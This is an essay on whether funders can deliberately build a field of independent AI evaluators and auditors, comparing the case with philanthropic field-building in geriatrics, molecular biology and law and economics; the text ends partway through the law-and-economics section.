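# Can funders deliberately build a field of independent AI evaluators and auditors?

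## What a field is, and what AI evaluators do

Field-building means making grants to create or enlarge a body of people and organisations that do a certain kind of work, rather than to pay for particular results. American philanthropy has a long record of it. *Building a Field* (Cao Yu, Henderson-Frakes and Corral Peña, 2016) gives as an early case the campaign to reform medical education that the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching launched in 1906. Foundations also funded molecular biology, bioethics and the economic analysis of law at an early stage. Other ventures were funded too, but shrank when the money stopped or never won the support of scientists in neighbouring fields.

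A small number of outside organisations test the most capable AI models, investigate what went wrong when one misbehaves, and have begun to review the safety practices of the companies that train these models. Such companies are usually called "frontier developers", and an outside organisation that examines their models or safety claims is called a "third-party evaluator". Philanthropic money helped to start several of these evaluators. It is uncertain whether donors can turn them into a lasting field that can judge companies while depending on them for access. The record of earlier fields is the nearest thing to evidence.

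### From a list of grantees to a field

Forty organisations funded by the same foundation form a field only if they, and others the foundation does not fund, share methods, training, outlets for their results and a recognised claim to a kind of work. *The Strong Field Framework* (James Irvine Foundation, 2009) defines a field as a community of organisations and individuals who pursue a common goal with common approaches. It lists five components: shared identity, standards of practice, a knowledge base, leadership and grassroots support, and funding with supporting policy. Standards of practice include credentials that practitioners respect, and the knowledge base includes credible evidence that the practice works. Bridgespan, the consultancy that developed the framework, later used a looser definition. Its *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (2020) describes a field as a set of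 people and organisations working on a common problem, often with a common knowledge base. The stricter definition suits evaluators better because companies and regulators need to know whose findings to trust, and they cannot judge that from an evaluator's interest in the problem alone.

The Blue Shield of California Foundation learned the distinction from experience. From 2002 it gave operating grants to more than 100 domestic-violence agencies in the state. Cao Yu and colleagues recount that when the foundation studied the results in 2009, it found agencies that competed fiercely for money, reacted to one crisis after another and had developed a "fortress mentality" that kept them from working together. Between 2010 and 2015 the foundation spent $30.3 million, about half of it on training leaders, strengthening organisations and building networks between them. Most of the rest continued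 the operating grants.

Funders build research fields by paying for a fairly standard set of programmes and institutions. Fellowships bring in young people, and university chairs and research centres give them somewhere to work afterwards. Conferences and journals let members find and criticise each other's work. Professional bodies set standards and examinations so that outsiders can tell who is qualified.

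### What usually works, and what money does not buy

These purchases have a reasonable record. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed the histories of eight fields and movements for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He concluded that funders had already tried most of the "obvious" methods and that "those methods often work". His examples included workshops, courses, professorships and centres for a young academic field, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for an advocacy movement.

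Muehlhauser's typical case is geriatrics, the medical care of old people. In the early 1980s, the John A. Hartford Foundation decided to focus almost entirely on it. The foundation paid for centres, doctoral and postdoctoral posts, new curricula, and training for teachers and practitioners. It also worked with grantees to get geriatric questions into medical licensing examinations, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Some disappointed, but many worked well. Muehlhauser saw little doubt that the American specialty would have grown much more slowly without them.

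He also found that fields differ greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events. American environmentalism owed more to outside events. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who told Gallup that air and water pollution deserved more government attention rose from 17 to 53 percent, and no donor's strategy explains the rise. Foundations did give seed money to nearly every new environmental organisation in those years, but the largest organisations got most of their money from members and small donors. One of the movement's best legal tools, the federal requirement to prepare environmental impact statements, came from a senator's bill in which the major groups had played almost no part.

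The two findings are in tension because a funder can pay for the standard items with some confidence but cannot buy the scandal or statute that makes other people need the field. Muehlhauser also said he had worked quickly. He studied only bioethics with any thoroughness and warned that his impressions of the other cases were even more likely to be wrong.

### Four conditions, and how each can fail alone

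*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) offers four propositions about when new intellectual movements emerge and succeed. Muehlhauser (2014) sets them out in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* before interviewing Frickel about them. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the prevailing view. It does better when it has access to resources such as funding and jobs, has places where members can meet possible recruits, and frames its ideas in ways that resonate with people already in the area. Frickel's underlying claim was that good ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support.

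Recruits and acceptance matter just as much to a field of evaluators. The theory omits clients, which is reasonable for schools of thought, but auditors can't survive without them. It also doesn't cover what happens when the funding stops. Adding these two gives four conditions to look for: a talent pipeline, client demand, legitimacy, and survival after the funder leaves.

A talent pipeline consists of the fellowships, courses and posts through which people enter a field and stay in it. It can fail even when the need is plain and the specialty has its own examination, as happened in geriatrics. *Supply and Geographic Distribution of Geriatric Physicians and Geriatric Nurse Practitioners* cites a federal projection that demand for geriatricians would exceed supply by 26,980 full-time posts in 2025. In that year's national match, young doctors filled only 145 of 388 fellowship places, according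 to the University of Pittsburgh Department of Medicine. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies most of those who pass the geriatrics examination. Its *Geriatric Medicine Diplomate Report 2026* shows that the number of certified geriatricians fell this year and has fallen relative to population over two decades. That decline overlaps with the Hartford grants, when the foundation could pay for training places and curricula but too few doctors wanted the career.

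Client demand means that companies, purchasers, insurers or governments need the work strongly enough to pay for it or require it. In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation launched a programme to give donors good information about charities. It wanted this information to influence a tenth of individual giving in the United States, or $20 billion, by 2015. The programme increased the supply of information, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Hewlett Ends Effort to Get Donors to Make Dispassionate Choices on Giving*, but it did little to change how donors gave. Research in 2010 had found that only 3 percent of individual donors compared charities' performance before giving, and the foundation decided to wind the programme down. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator the programme had supported, put its total cost at $12 million over eight years. He argued, in a passage the foundation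 reprinted, that the effect on GiveWell alone would probably justify the expense.

A field has legitimacy when the people whose cooperation or belief it needs accept its authority. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, had devoted advocates and philanthropic support from the 1960s on, but established cryobiologists shut its practitioners out of their societies. Muehlhauser thought this hostility might have stunted cryonics, but allowed that doubts about whether revival is possible could be the whole explanation.

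Funder exit, the planned or unplanned departure of a field's founding funder, is normal. *Exit Strategies* (2017) reports that many permanent foundations have funded time-limited initiatives since the late 1990s. It also cites an estimate that 19 percent of family foundations established between 2010 and 2014 plan to spend all their assets and close, compared with 3 percent of those created before 1970. The Hewlett Foundation supported nearly every part of the conflict resolution field for two decades. When that support ended, the field had theorists, practitioners and working organisations, but all the parts Hewlett had funded had to look for new money at once.

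### A test of success

The natural measure of success for a field that a donor started is whether it survives on other income after the donor leaves. That is enough for geriatrics but not for auditing, because auditors are paid by those they judge. Financial auditing has supported itself on fees for generations and still failed at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat those collapses as a warning of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients.

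The members of a field that judges others must therefore also be able to publish findings that are unwelcome to those who pay them or grant them access. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a field meets this requirement, because an evaluator that softens its conclusions to keep a client looks much like one that found nothing wrong. Passing both parts of the test also doesn't show that a field does any good. A field could outlive its founder and publish unwelcome findings while using methods that miss the dangers it exists to find.

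### Three kinds of work on AI

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" for anything an outsider does to an AI system, but three activities should be kept separate because they require different evidence and put different pressures on the evaluator.

Testing a model means finding out what it can do or tends to do, e.g. whether it can write working code to break into a computer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes several ways outsiders contribute. They may confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the method. They may apply their own methods, including deliberate attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. Or they may supplement the developer's staff with specialist knowledge, in which case they act more as contractors than as judges. On the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they expect to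 yield useful results, so the company under examination decides when an outsider looks and how closely.

Incident investigators start from a failure or near miss and work backwards through logs, system settings and staff recollections. The developer holds most of this material and has the most reason to withhold it when the event is embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues say serious incidents should be among the events that trigger a new review. They also draw a lesson from aviation, that near misses are often early signs of a later failure.

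Auditing compliance means checking a company's practices against a stated standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own published safety policy. Auditors need records of decisions and interviews with staff as well as access to models, and they conclude with a finding on whether the company meets the standard. The Forum's report on third-party assessment explicitly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance.

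A model can pass an accurate test and the result can still mislead about the company. Even if an evaluator finds a developer's main public model well protected, the developer may run a less restricted version internally or loosen a filter the following week. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without any of the safeguards the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one part as if it stood for the whole organisation, and this is their main argument for auditing companies as well as models.

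### Frontier AI auditing and its levels of assurance

Their proposal combines "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims" with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification here means establishing whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

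According to the paper, auditing in this full sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Developers took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which examine AI models, so it is partly a proposal by people in the field to expand it. That makes its description of the field's current weaknesses more credible, but it is also a reason to treat its case for more auditing with a little more caution.

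The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. In the table below, black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, white-box access means full access to its internals, and gray-box access lies between them. The costs and dates are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues from January 2026.

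| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000; feasible already |
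| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; gray-box access, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests; gaps between policy and practice | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Possibly several million dollars a year; early 2027 at best |
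| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year; late 2027 at best |

The important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can catch mistakes and carelessness but has to assume that the company is not actively lying. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and a typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular danger. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

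The scheme covers auditors' pay as well as their access. At AAL-2, auditors should spread their revenue over several clients, and at AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay them. An auditor who must rule out deception by a client is poorly placed to do so if that client also decides whether to renew the contract.

### What the history of fields can prove

Successful fields are better documented than failed ones, because they produce journals, societies and memoirs, while a field that dies young may leave only a grant file. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because helpful sources were available, and partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk research that his employer was then funding. For the Hartford grants, he relied mainly on a conversation with the foundation's Norman Volk and also used its annual report. Funders seldom publish anything about programmes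 that disappointed them, which is why GiveWell remarked on Hewlett's unusual transparency about ending its work on charity information. Bridgespan reviewed more than 35 fields and found that relatively few had progressed to what it calls impact at scale, so the famous cases are probably not typical.

Attribution is harder still, since a field might have grown without its funder. Muehlhauser's reading suggested that bioethics would have developed much more slowly without its early donors, but he added that it was "hard to know for sure". Formal evaluations do not always help. When the Hewlett Foundation (2011) sought an evaluator for its charity-information programme, it asked for a quantitative study over time that would show direct attribution, but conceded that this might not be realistic straight away. The evaluators of the Blue Shield programme interviewed 316 people and found that the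 share of one training cohort active in statewide leadership had risen from 20 to 63 percent, but people who join a leadership programme may well have been on their way to such roles already. Of the three authors who reported the result, one worked for the foundation and two worked for the firm it had hired as evaluator.

Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies by design do not produce general knowledge, and that he wanted explicit comparisons across disciplines and countries. Failures are worth particular attention in such comparisons because they are easier to interpret. For example, Hewlett paid for charity ratings, but most donors went on giving as before. We can conclude that supplying ratings did not create demand for them without having to estimate what would have happened without the grants.

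## Molecular biology and the Rockefeller Foundation

Molecular biology explains living things through the structure and behaviour of their molecules, above all proteins and DNA. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Philanthropy as Field Builder* lists it among the fields the foundation helped to "spark". Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, credits the foundation with establishing the new science "almost singlehandedly". Historians have disputed such claims since 1982, but they agree that the field flourished after the foundation turned to other work.

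### A physicist takes charge of a biology programme

Before the 1930s, Rockefeller money for science went almost entirely into buildings and endowments. In *The Management of Science*, a history based on the foundation's archives, Robert Kohler (1976) puts Rockefeller spending on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933 at $45 million, most of it for a few major institutions. The policy was to "make the peaks higher" and let competition improve the other institutions. It also protected the foundation politically, since critics could hardly accuse it of telling scientists what to study if each university decided how to use the money. By the mid-1920s, American universities had grown too large for capital grants to give the foundation much influence over academic science as a whole. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the separate Rockefeller boards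 into a single foundation that would concentrate on research.

Warren Weaver became director of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. He had taught at the University of Wisconsin and worked in mathematics and classical physics, but had no training in biology. Serrano-Bosquet and Caponi (2014), in *Warren Weaver y el Programa de Biología Experimental de la Fundación Rockefeller*, explain that the foundation's president, Max Mason, had been Weaver's teacher and co-author and wanted someone he trusted to restructure the programme. Weaver's predecessor, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, had proposed basic research for agriculture and forestry, but resigned in August 1931. If Spoehr had stayed, the foundation might have built a different field. Kohler therefore regards the choice of subject as largely a historical accident.

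Weaver was convinced that the long-range future of physical science lay in its application to biology. Biologists had held similar hopes for decades and knew how hard the research was, but Weaver, as an outsider, thought about large problems rather than the boundaries between disciplines. His first plan, in autumn 1932, also included psychology, earth science, the structure of matter and the theory of probability. Mason cut most of this, and the trustees ended the small earth-science programme in 1934. Money was short because the yield on the foundation's securities had fallen from 6.59 percent of book value in 1929 to 4.21 percent in 1933. Kohler argues that the shortage helped Weaver by leaving him with a coherent programme on one theme.

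Weaver still had to persuade the trustees that such research was useful during a depression. Some people blamed physical science for the slump and wanted a moratorium on research. Weaver therefore allied himself with Alan Gregg, who ran the medical division, and presented his work as part of a "psychobiology" that would bring human behaviour under rational control. In a report of February 1934 he asked whether genetics might allow people to breed "superior men". Three years later Fosdick, by then president, gave endocrinology and sex research to Gregg. Weaver was no longer responsible for the human applications he had advertised and could concentrate on basic science. He coined the name "molecular biology" in 1938.

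### Fellowships, project grants and instruments

The foundation started with fellowships, which it had funded since 1919 through the National Research Council, whose committees of scientists chose the fellows. It spent $1.86 million on them between 1929 and 1932. Weaver added a fellowship programme in "vital processes", an early name for his field. He also planned grants of $100 to $1,000 to support former fellows' research once they had their first university post.

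From 1933 Weaver mainly used what the foundation called project grants, which paid a scientist or small group about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, to apply a physical technique to a biological problem. He had hoped to rely on larger grants to institutions, but the financial crisis forced the foundation to suspend them. He soon came to prefer project grants because he could select each one himself and the universities paid the overheads. According to Kohler, he had chosen 39 projects by the end of 1934, 31 of them in the United States. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in endocrinology and nutrition, and six in genetics. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the foundation's records, names the California Institute of Technology and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala as recipients of major grants. As the economy recovered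 in late 1936, Weaver again began looking for larger grants to make to institutions, such as one then pending for chemistry at Oxford.

Much of this money went into new instruments and methods. The Svedberg, a Swedish chemist, received a grant to develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. The machine spins a solution so fast that large molecules such as proteins settle out, and scientists can estimate their size from how fast they settle. The foundation later paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh received a grant to use radioactive isotopes in physiology as labels for tracing substances through the body. In 1934 Harold Urey and colleagues at Columbia University received money for similar work with heavy water.

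When Weaver arrived, the foundation was already funding X-ray crystallography, which uses the way a crystal scatters X-rays to work out how its atoms are arranged. Mason had made grants for it to Linus Pauling, William Bragg and Max von Laue. Weaver extended the funding to William Astbury, who applied the method to very large biological molecules. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that Rockefeller grants also paid for X-ray equipment and many of the assistants at the Cambridge laboratory where James Watson and Francis Crick determined the structure of DNA in 1953.

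Weaver also deliberately limited what he funded. He kept support for embryology small because he thought the new techniques would not help it much for some time. Within nutrition, he supported only the biochemistry of vitamins, since government agencies and drug companies already paid for the rest. Biophysics was "still for the most part an orphan subject", he wrote in 1938, and able young physicists hesitated to enter a profession with so few permanent jobs. To develop the field, the foundation would have had to endow chairs, build laboratories and recruit systematically, which it was unwilling to do.

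He put most of his money into biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology instead. These disciplines already had laboratories, recruits and agreed problems, so a few thousand dollars a year could change what a group worked on. He is one of the most admired field-builders in philanthropy, but he declined to create a profession from nothing when he had the chance. His programme is therefore a poor precedent for donors who want to build a field without existing departments or careers.

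### Kohler, Abir-Am and the replies

Kohler describes Weaver as a "manager of science", meaning someone who sets research priorities on a national scale without running a laboratory. Weaver surveyed whole disciplines, decided where they were weak and looked for scientists to carry out schemes that fitted his plan. He could often influence a proposal discreetly before the foundation approved it. According to Kohler, this required money, a president who would defend Weaver and trustees who accepted that science could be managed.

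Some scientists objected. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, reviewed the programme for the trustees in 1934. He argued that physical and chemical methods were general tools and hardly a new programme, and that grants would tempt scientists away from the questions that interested them. He also found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology. Fosdick admitted that money gave a foundation the power to set intellectual fashions, and he had doubts about Weaver's zeal, but he kept the programme and told its officers to select projects more carefully.

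The best evidence for Weaver's influence comes from biochemistry. Few of his grantees in that area were conventional biochemists, and the older leaders of the American discipline were not among them. Kohler writes that by the late 1930s a new generation had emerged that could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and that many of its members came from the Rockefeller programme. Weaver himself was more restrained in 1936. He acknowledged that a considerable part of the support had increased the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature, and said that the deeper effects were still more potential than actual.

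The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard story in 1982, in an argument set out by García Deister (2011) in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. In the 1930s the foundation's policy was to transfer techniques from physics and chemistry into biology, and it chose scientists who could do this and were also good administrators. Abir-Am called the result a "colonisation" of biology by physics, designed to produce rapid progress. She accepted that the foundation was among the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960, but argued that this did not show its policy was important in establishing molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. In her view the foundation had sped up the spread of molecular methods through the life sciences, which is a smaller achievement than creating a field.

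The historians John Fuerst, Ditta Bartels, Robert Olby and Edward Yoxen replied to Abir-Am in 1984. Fuerst argued that physics had supplied techniques for old biological problems and had also defined which problems molecular biologists would study. Yoxen had already written that the foundation used its grants to change what counted as an explanation in biology. If they were right, the foundation influenced how biologists thought as well as paying for their equipment. Abir-Am answered that her critics had mistaken the foundation's philosophy for its policy. She accepted that the officers believed biology could be reduced to physics and chemistry, but argued that they used their money to organise the transfer of techniques.

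García Deister agrees with Abir-Am and tests the point on a famous discovery. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod of the Pasteur Institute in Paris published a model of how a bacterium switches on the genes it needs to digest lactose. Gene regulation was not among the "central problems of biology" in the fifteen-year, $6 million plan that Pauling sent the foundation in 1945, though historians often present the model as the solution to one of the fundamental problems the foundation had set out to fund. Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant in bacteria, and Monod was studying how bacteria come to produce particular enzymes. They recognised only during the work that their results might reflect the same phenomenon. The foundation did support Monod in the mid-1950s, chiefly with apparatus.

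Lists of prizewinners are weak evidence of the effect of Weaver's funding. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline* counts 47 Nobel laureates who received significant Rockefeller support before their prizes. That total covers every research institution the Rockefellers founded, not just Weaver's division, and gifted scientists might have won without the support.

The modest version of the claim, which Abir-Am herself accepted, seems to me the best supported. Large private foundations were the main patrons of academic science in the United States before the Second World War, so a biochemist who wanted an ultracentrifuge in 1936 had few other sources of money. It is reasonable to believe that Weaver brought the new methods into biology sooner, but much harder to show that the discipline of the 1960s would not have formed without him.

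### Government money replaces the foundation's

The experimental biology programme ran from 1933 to 1951. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver planned the exit and urged the foundation to move into agriculture, where biological research could help breed better crops. By the 1950s government and industry had begun to fund molecular biology on a larger scale than a private foundation could. The foundation withdrew gradually, as its later grants to Monod show.

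Rapid progress in the laboratory helped to attract the new money, but the war had also changed how governments treated science. García Deister cites the historian Susan Wright, who found that government grants for specific objectives grew so much just after the war that they pushed private foundations to the margins. France followed a little later, after Charles de Gaulle took power in 1958. His government created an agency to manage state support for research, and it chose Monod and his colleagues, whom the Rockefeller Foundation had helped to equip, to advise on a programme in molecular biology.

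Universities and research institutes had meanwhile taken on much of the continuing cost. They already paid the overheads on Weaver's project grants, and a young scientist who had mastered isotopes could look for a post in an established discipline such as biochemistry. In 1930s biophysics, by contrast, fellowships alone would have trained people for jobs that hardly existed. New departments came later, and the Pasteur Institute, for instance, had only just created its department of cellular genetics when it appointed Jacob to direct it in 1960.

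The foundation could therefore leave with little risk to the field. Its earlier departures had been harder. In the early 1930s the trustees were so worried about the cost of winding up the previous decade's programmes that they appointed two committees to estimate it.

### No client and no permission

Molecular biologists never had to find customers for their results, because their patrons paid for research in the hope that it would prove useful and were prepared to wait. David Edsall, dean of the Harvard Medical School and a trustee, expected decades of "slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" but still favoured supporting promising schemes. When governments took over the funding, their support did not depend on companies buying the research either.

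Molecular biologists also studied proteins and bacteria, so they had no research subjects who could refuse to take part in an experiment or demand to see the results before publication. A laboratory with an ultracentrifuge could examine any samples it could obtain, and rivals with similar equipment could check the findings. Molecular biologists needed acceptance mainly from other scientists.

AI evaluators can work in much the same way on models with downloadable weights, but not on unreleased models or internal safety records. Government research funding could replace the donor's money, as it did in molecular biology, but would not by itself oblige a company to open its records.

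## Law and economics and the Olin Foundation

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to predict how legal rules affect behaviour and to judge whether their benefits exceed their costs. Under its account of negligence, for example, a factory owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

The donors behind law and economics wanted to influence courts, so they needed law schools and judges to accept the subject, whereas the Rockefeller Foundation's molecular biologists mainly had to convince other scientists. The largest donor was the John M. Olin Foundation. Olin, the heir to a chemicals and ammunition business, set it up in 1953, and it closed in 2005, as he had instructed.

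### Manne's courses and Olin's grants

The standard history is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles, which Muehlhauser summarises and largely accepts. Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly with private money, since the Volker Fund paid to bring one of the field's founders there. Early scholars found plenty of easy work. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out that in bankruptcy a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

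Henry Manne, a law professor, did much to spread the subject beyond Chicago. Administrators backed his first attempt, at the University of Rochester in the late 1960s, and the faculty was sympathetic. It failed because he could not attract enough donors, according to a literature review by the Urban Institute. He then founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami. Olin first funded it in 1974, with a grant of $100,000, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. In its first year the centre taught economics to law professors, congressional aides and law review editors, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). The course for federal judges followed in 1976. Olin also paid for economists to take law degrees, an early counterpart of today's training programmes for AI safety researchers. Of the 33 fellows, 16 went on to academic posts.

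Manne had lacked money at Rochester. When he moved the centre to Emory University in 1980, he had Olin's money but little support from the administration, and the project failed there. The centre finally settled at George Mason University, where he became dean of the law school and built the curriculum around economics.

In the early 1980s the foundation began funding similar programmes at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989 Olin-funded programmes opened at eight more universities, including Stanford, Columbia and Toronto. The grants paid for seminars, faculty research and student fellowships.

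The foundation spent more than $68 million on law and economics. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* splits this into roughly $50 million for work within law schools and $20 million for individual research and special programmes. Muehlhauser counts at least $4.45 million from Olin and other conservative foundations between 1985 and 1989. Mayer's *How Right-Wing Billionaires Infiltrated Higher Education* (2016), a hostile account of the foundation, reports that nearly 80 law schools taught the subject by 1990. Olin therefore seems to have spent most of this money after the subject had spread, so the total is a poor guide to what it cost to start the field.

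### How the donors changed their strategy

Muehlhauser was struck that conservative donors had criticised their own strategy and changed it. The problem they saw was with the public-interest law firms that conservatives had set up, not with law and economics, which was already doing well. These firms were organised by region and stayed close to local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when state intervention helped their companies.

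In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report on these failures for the Scaife Foundation. He recommended that conservative legal groups depend less on business, specialise by issue, work mainly near Washington and compete with liberals in the universities. He also criticised work that was easy to count but achieved little, such as amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court). Several foundations stopped paying for what he had criticised. By the 1990s they were funding new organisations such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and the Institute for Justice, which took important cases to the Supreme Court.

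The Olin Foundation also changed its strategy. Mayer writes that it first supported little-known colleges where conservative ideas were welcome, then decided this would never have much effect. James Piereson, who later directed the foundation, described its new strategy as establishing "beachheads", small programmes at the most prestigious universities that other universities would imitate.

Teles thought these donors succeeded because they funded a range of projects, stayed close to the people they funded and trusted their own judgement over numerical measures. He warned against copying their organisations, which they had designed to address weaknesses particular to American conservatism. His advice about judgement calls for some caution because it rests mainly on donors who succeeded.

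### Harvard and UCLA

By 1985 a public quarrel between left-wing and conservative professors had split Harvard Law School and angered many of its alumni. One of those alumni, the Olin trustee George Gillespie, contacted Phillip Areeda, a conservative professor who had been at school with him, and offered the foundation's help. By Mayer's count, the foundation eventually spent $18 million on the resulting centre.

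The Harvard Crimson's *New Program Ties Ec and Law* reported that an early grant of $900,000 to Harvard paid for courses, visiting lecturers, conferences, student research fellowships and two $2,000 prizes for the best papers. Steven Shavell, the programme's director, said the law school had offered courses and seminars in law and economics for years and that the grant had prompted it to draw them together.

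Olin's funding did not last at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* lists UCLA with Chicago and Miami among the first centres the foundation funded. Mayer reports that the law school rejected Olin's money, arguing that the foundation was exploiting students' financial need to "indoctrinate them with a particular ideology".

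Payments to students cannot be the whole explanation. In 1993 the Alliance for Justice, a liberal group, revealed that Olin was also paying students to take law-and-economics classes at Georgetown and attend workshops at Columbia. By Mayer's account, UCLA was the only school to refuse. Harvard's arrangement was easier to defend because professors there already worked on the subject and students were paid for research that others could read and criticise. This suggests that donors are safer supporting research a university already values than paying people to be taught a doctrine. The evidence is thin, however, because Mayer devotes only one sentence to UCLA and does not describe what happened inside the school.

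The prestige of the host is easier to assess. Manne had been teaching the subject for years at less prominent universities, and Teles writes that other legal academics regarded him as marginal. Rival schools found a programme at Harvard much harder to dismiss.

Piereson was frank that it was useful for law and economics to look neutral. "I saw it as a way into the law schools," he told The New York Times in 2005. He would have preferred to fund conservative constitutional law, but expected deans to reject that outright. The National Association of Scholars' *The Right-Wing Billionaires Are Going to Take Over Higher Education Hobgoblin* dismisses Mayer's alarm and argues that such donors can only slightly widen the range of views students hear. That may be true of students, but there is better evidence about judges.

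### Did the course change how judges ruled?

By 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended Manne's basic course, which lasted at least two weeks. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2024, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2026) tested whether the course affected judges' work by linking attendance records to about 200,000 federal appeals court decisions and about a million criminal sentences in federal district courts.

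A simple comparison of judges who attended with judges who did not would be misleading, because judges who already liked economics may have been keener to go. Ash and colleagues therefore left out those who never attended and compared judges who took the course at different times. In simplified form, their model is:

outcome = judge effect + court-and-year effect + γ × attended + controls + error

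"Attended" is 1 in the years after a judge took the course and 0 before, and γ is the estimated effect of the course. The judge effect removes lasting differences between judges, such as the party of the president who appointed them. The court-and-year effect limits the comparison to judges on the same court in the same year, who should receive similar cases because courts assign most cases at random.

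The method still assumes that judges did not choose to attend just as their views were changing. The admissions system makes this more plausible, because until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in order of application, so late applicants had to wait for another session. A judge's party did not predict the year of attendance, although age did.

Ash and colleagues measured economic language by how closely an opinion's vocabulary resembled a list of terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". The measure rose by about a third of a standard deviation in the years soon after the course, and by about half a standard deviation in the period before 1987, when the ideas were newer to judges. They found no lasting difference, but their design is poorly suited to finding one because the comparison judges later took the course too. Attendance did not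 increase the use of statistical language, so judges seem to have learned economic concepts more than quantitative methods.

Appeals judges also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. This result is less secure because, in most versions of the analysis, voting patterns were already shifting in the three years before attendance. Ash and colleagues concede that some judges may have signed up while they were becoming more conservative. This earlier shift disappears in several other versions of the analysis, but the main effect also disappears when each case is weighted equally, rather than each year a judge served.

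In the district courts, judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was about 8 points for non-drug crimes, but smaller and not statistically significant for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues connect this difference to instructors such as Milton Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs.

They also calculate that the course could account for 10 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. An earlier draft, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Law and Economics* (2018), put the share at 28 to 42 percent. Even the lower figure is only an illustration, because it depends on an estimated 5-point increase in conservative votes on economic cases. That estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so the data are consistent with no increase.

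### Companies that paid to train judges

In 1980 a Washington Post reporter pointed out that the course's 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, General Motors and Pfizer, almost always had a case before some federal judge. Manne later recalled that he had asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, in letters that emphasized antitrust law, and that all eleven had paid.

Henry Butler, a former director of the programme, answered the criticism in a 1999 history that Ash and colleagues quote. Any federal judge could apply, and Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting those whom particular contributors wanted to reach. Appointees of both parties, including the future Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, praised the teaching. The lecturers included the liberal economist Paul Samuelson. A New York Times reporter found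 judges in class six days a week, sometimes from nine in the morning until ten at night, though Mayer calls the courses free holidays.

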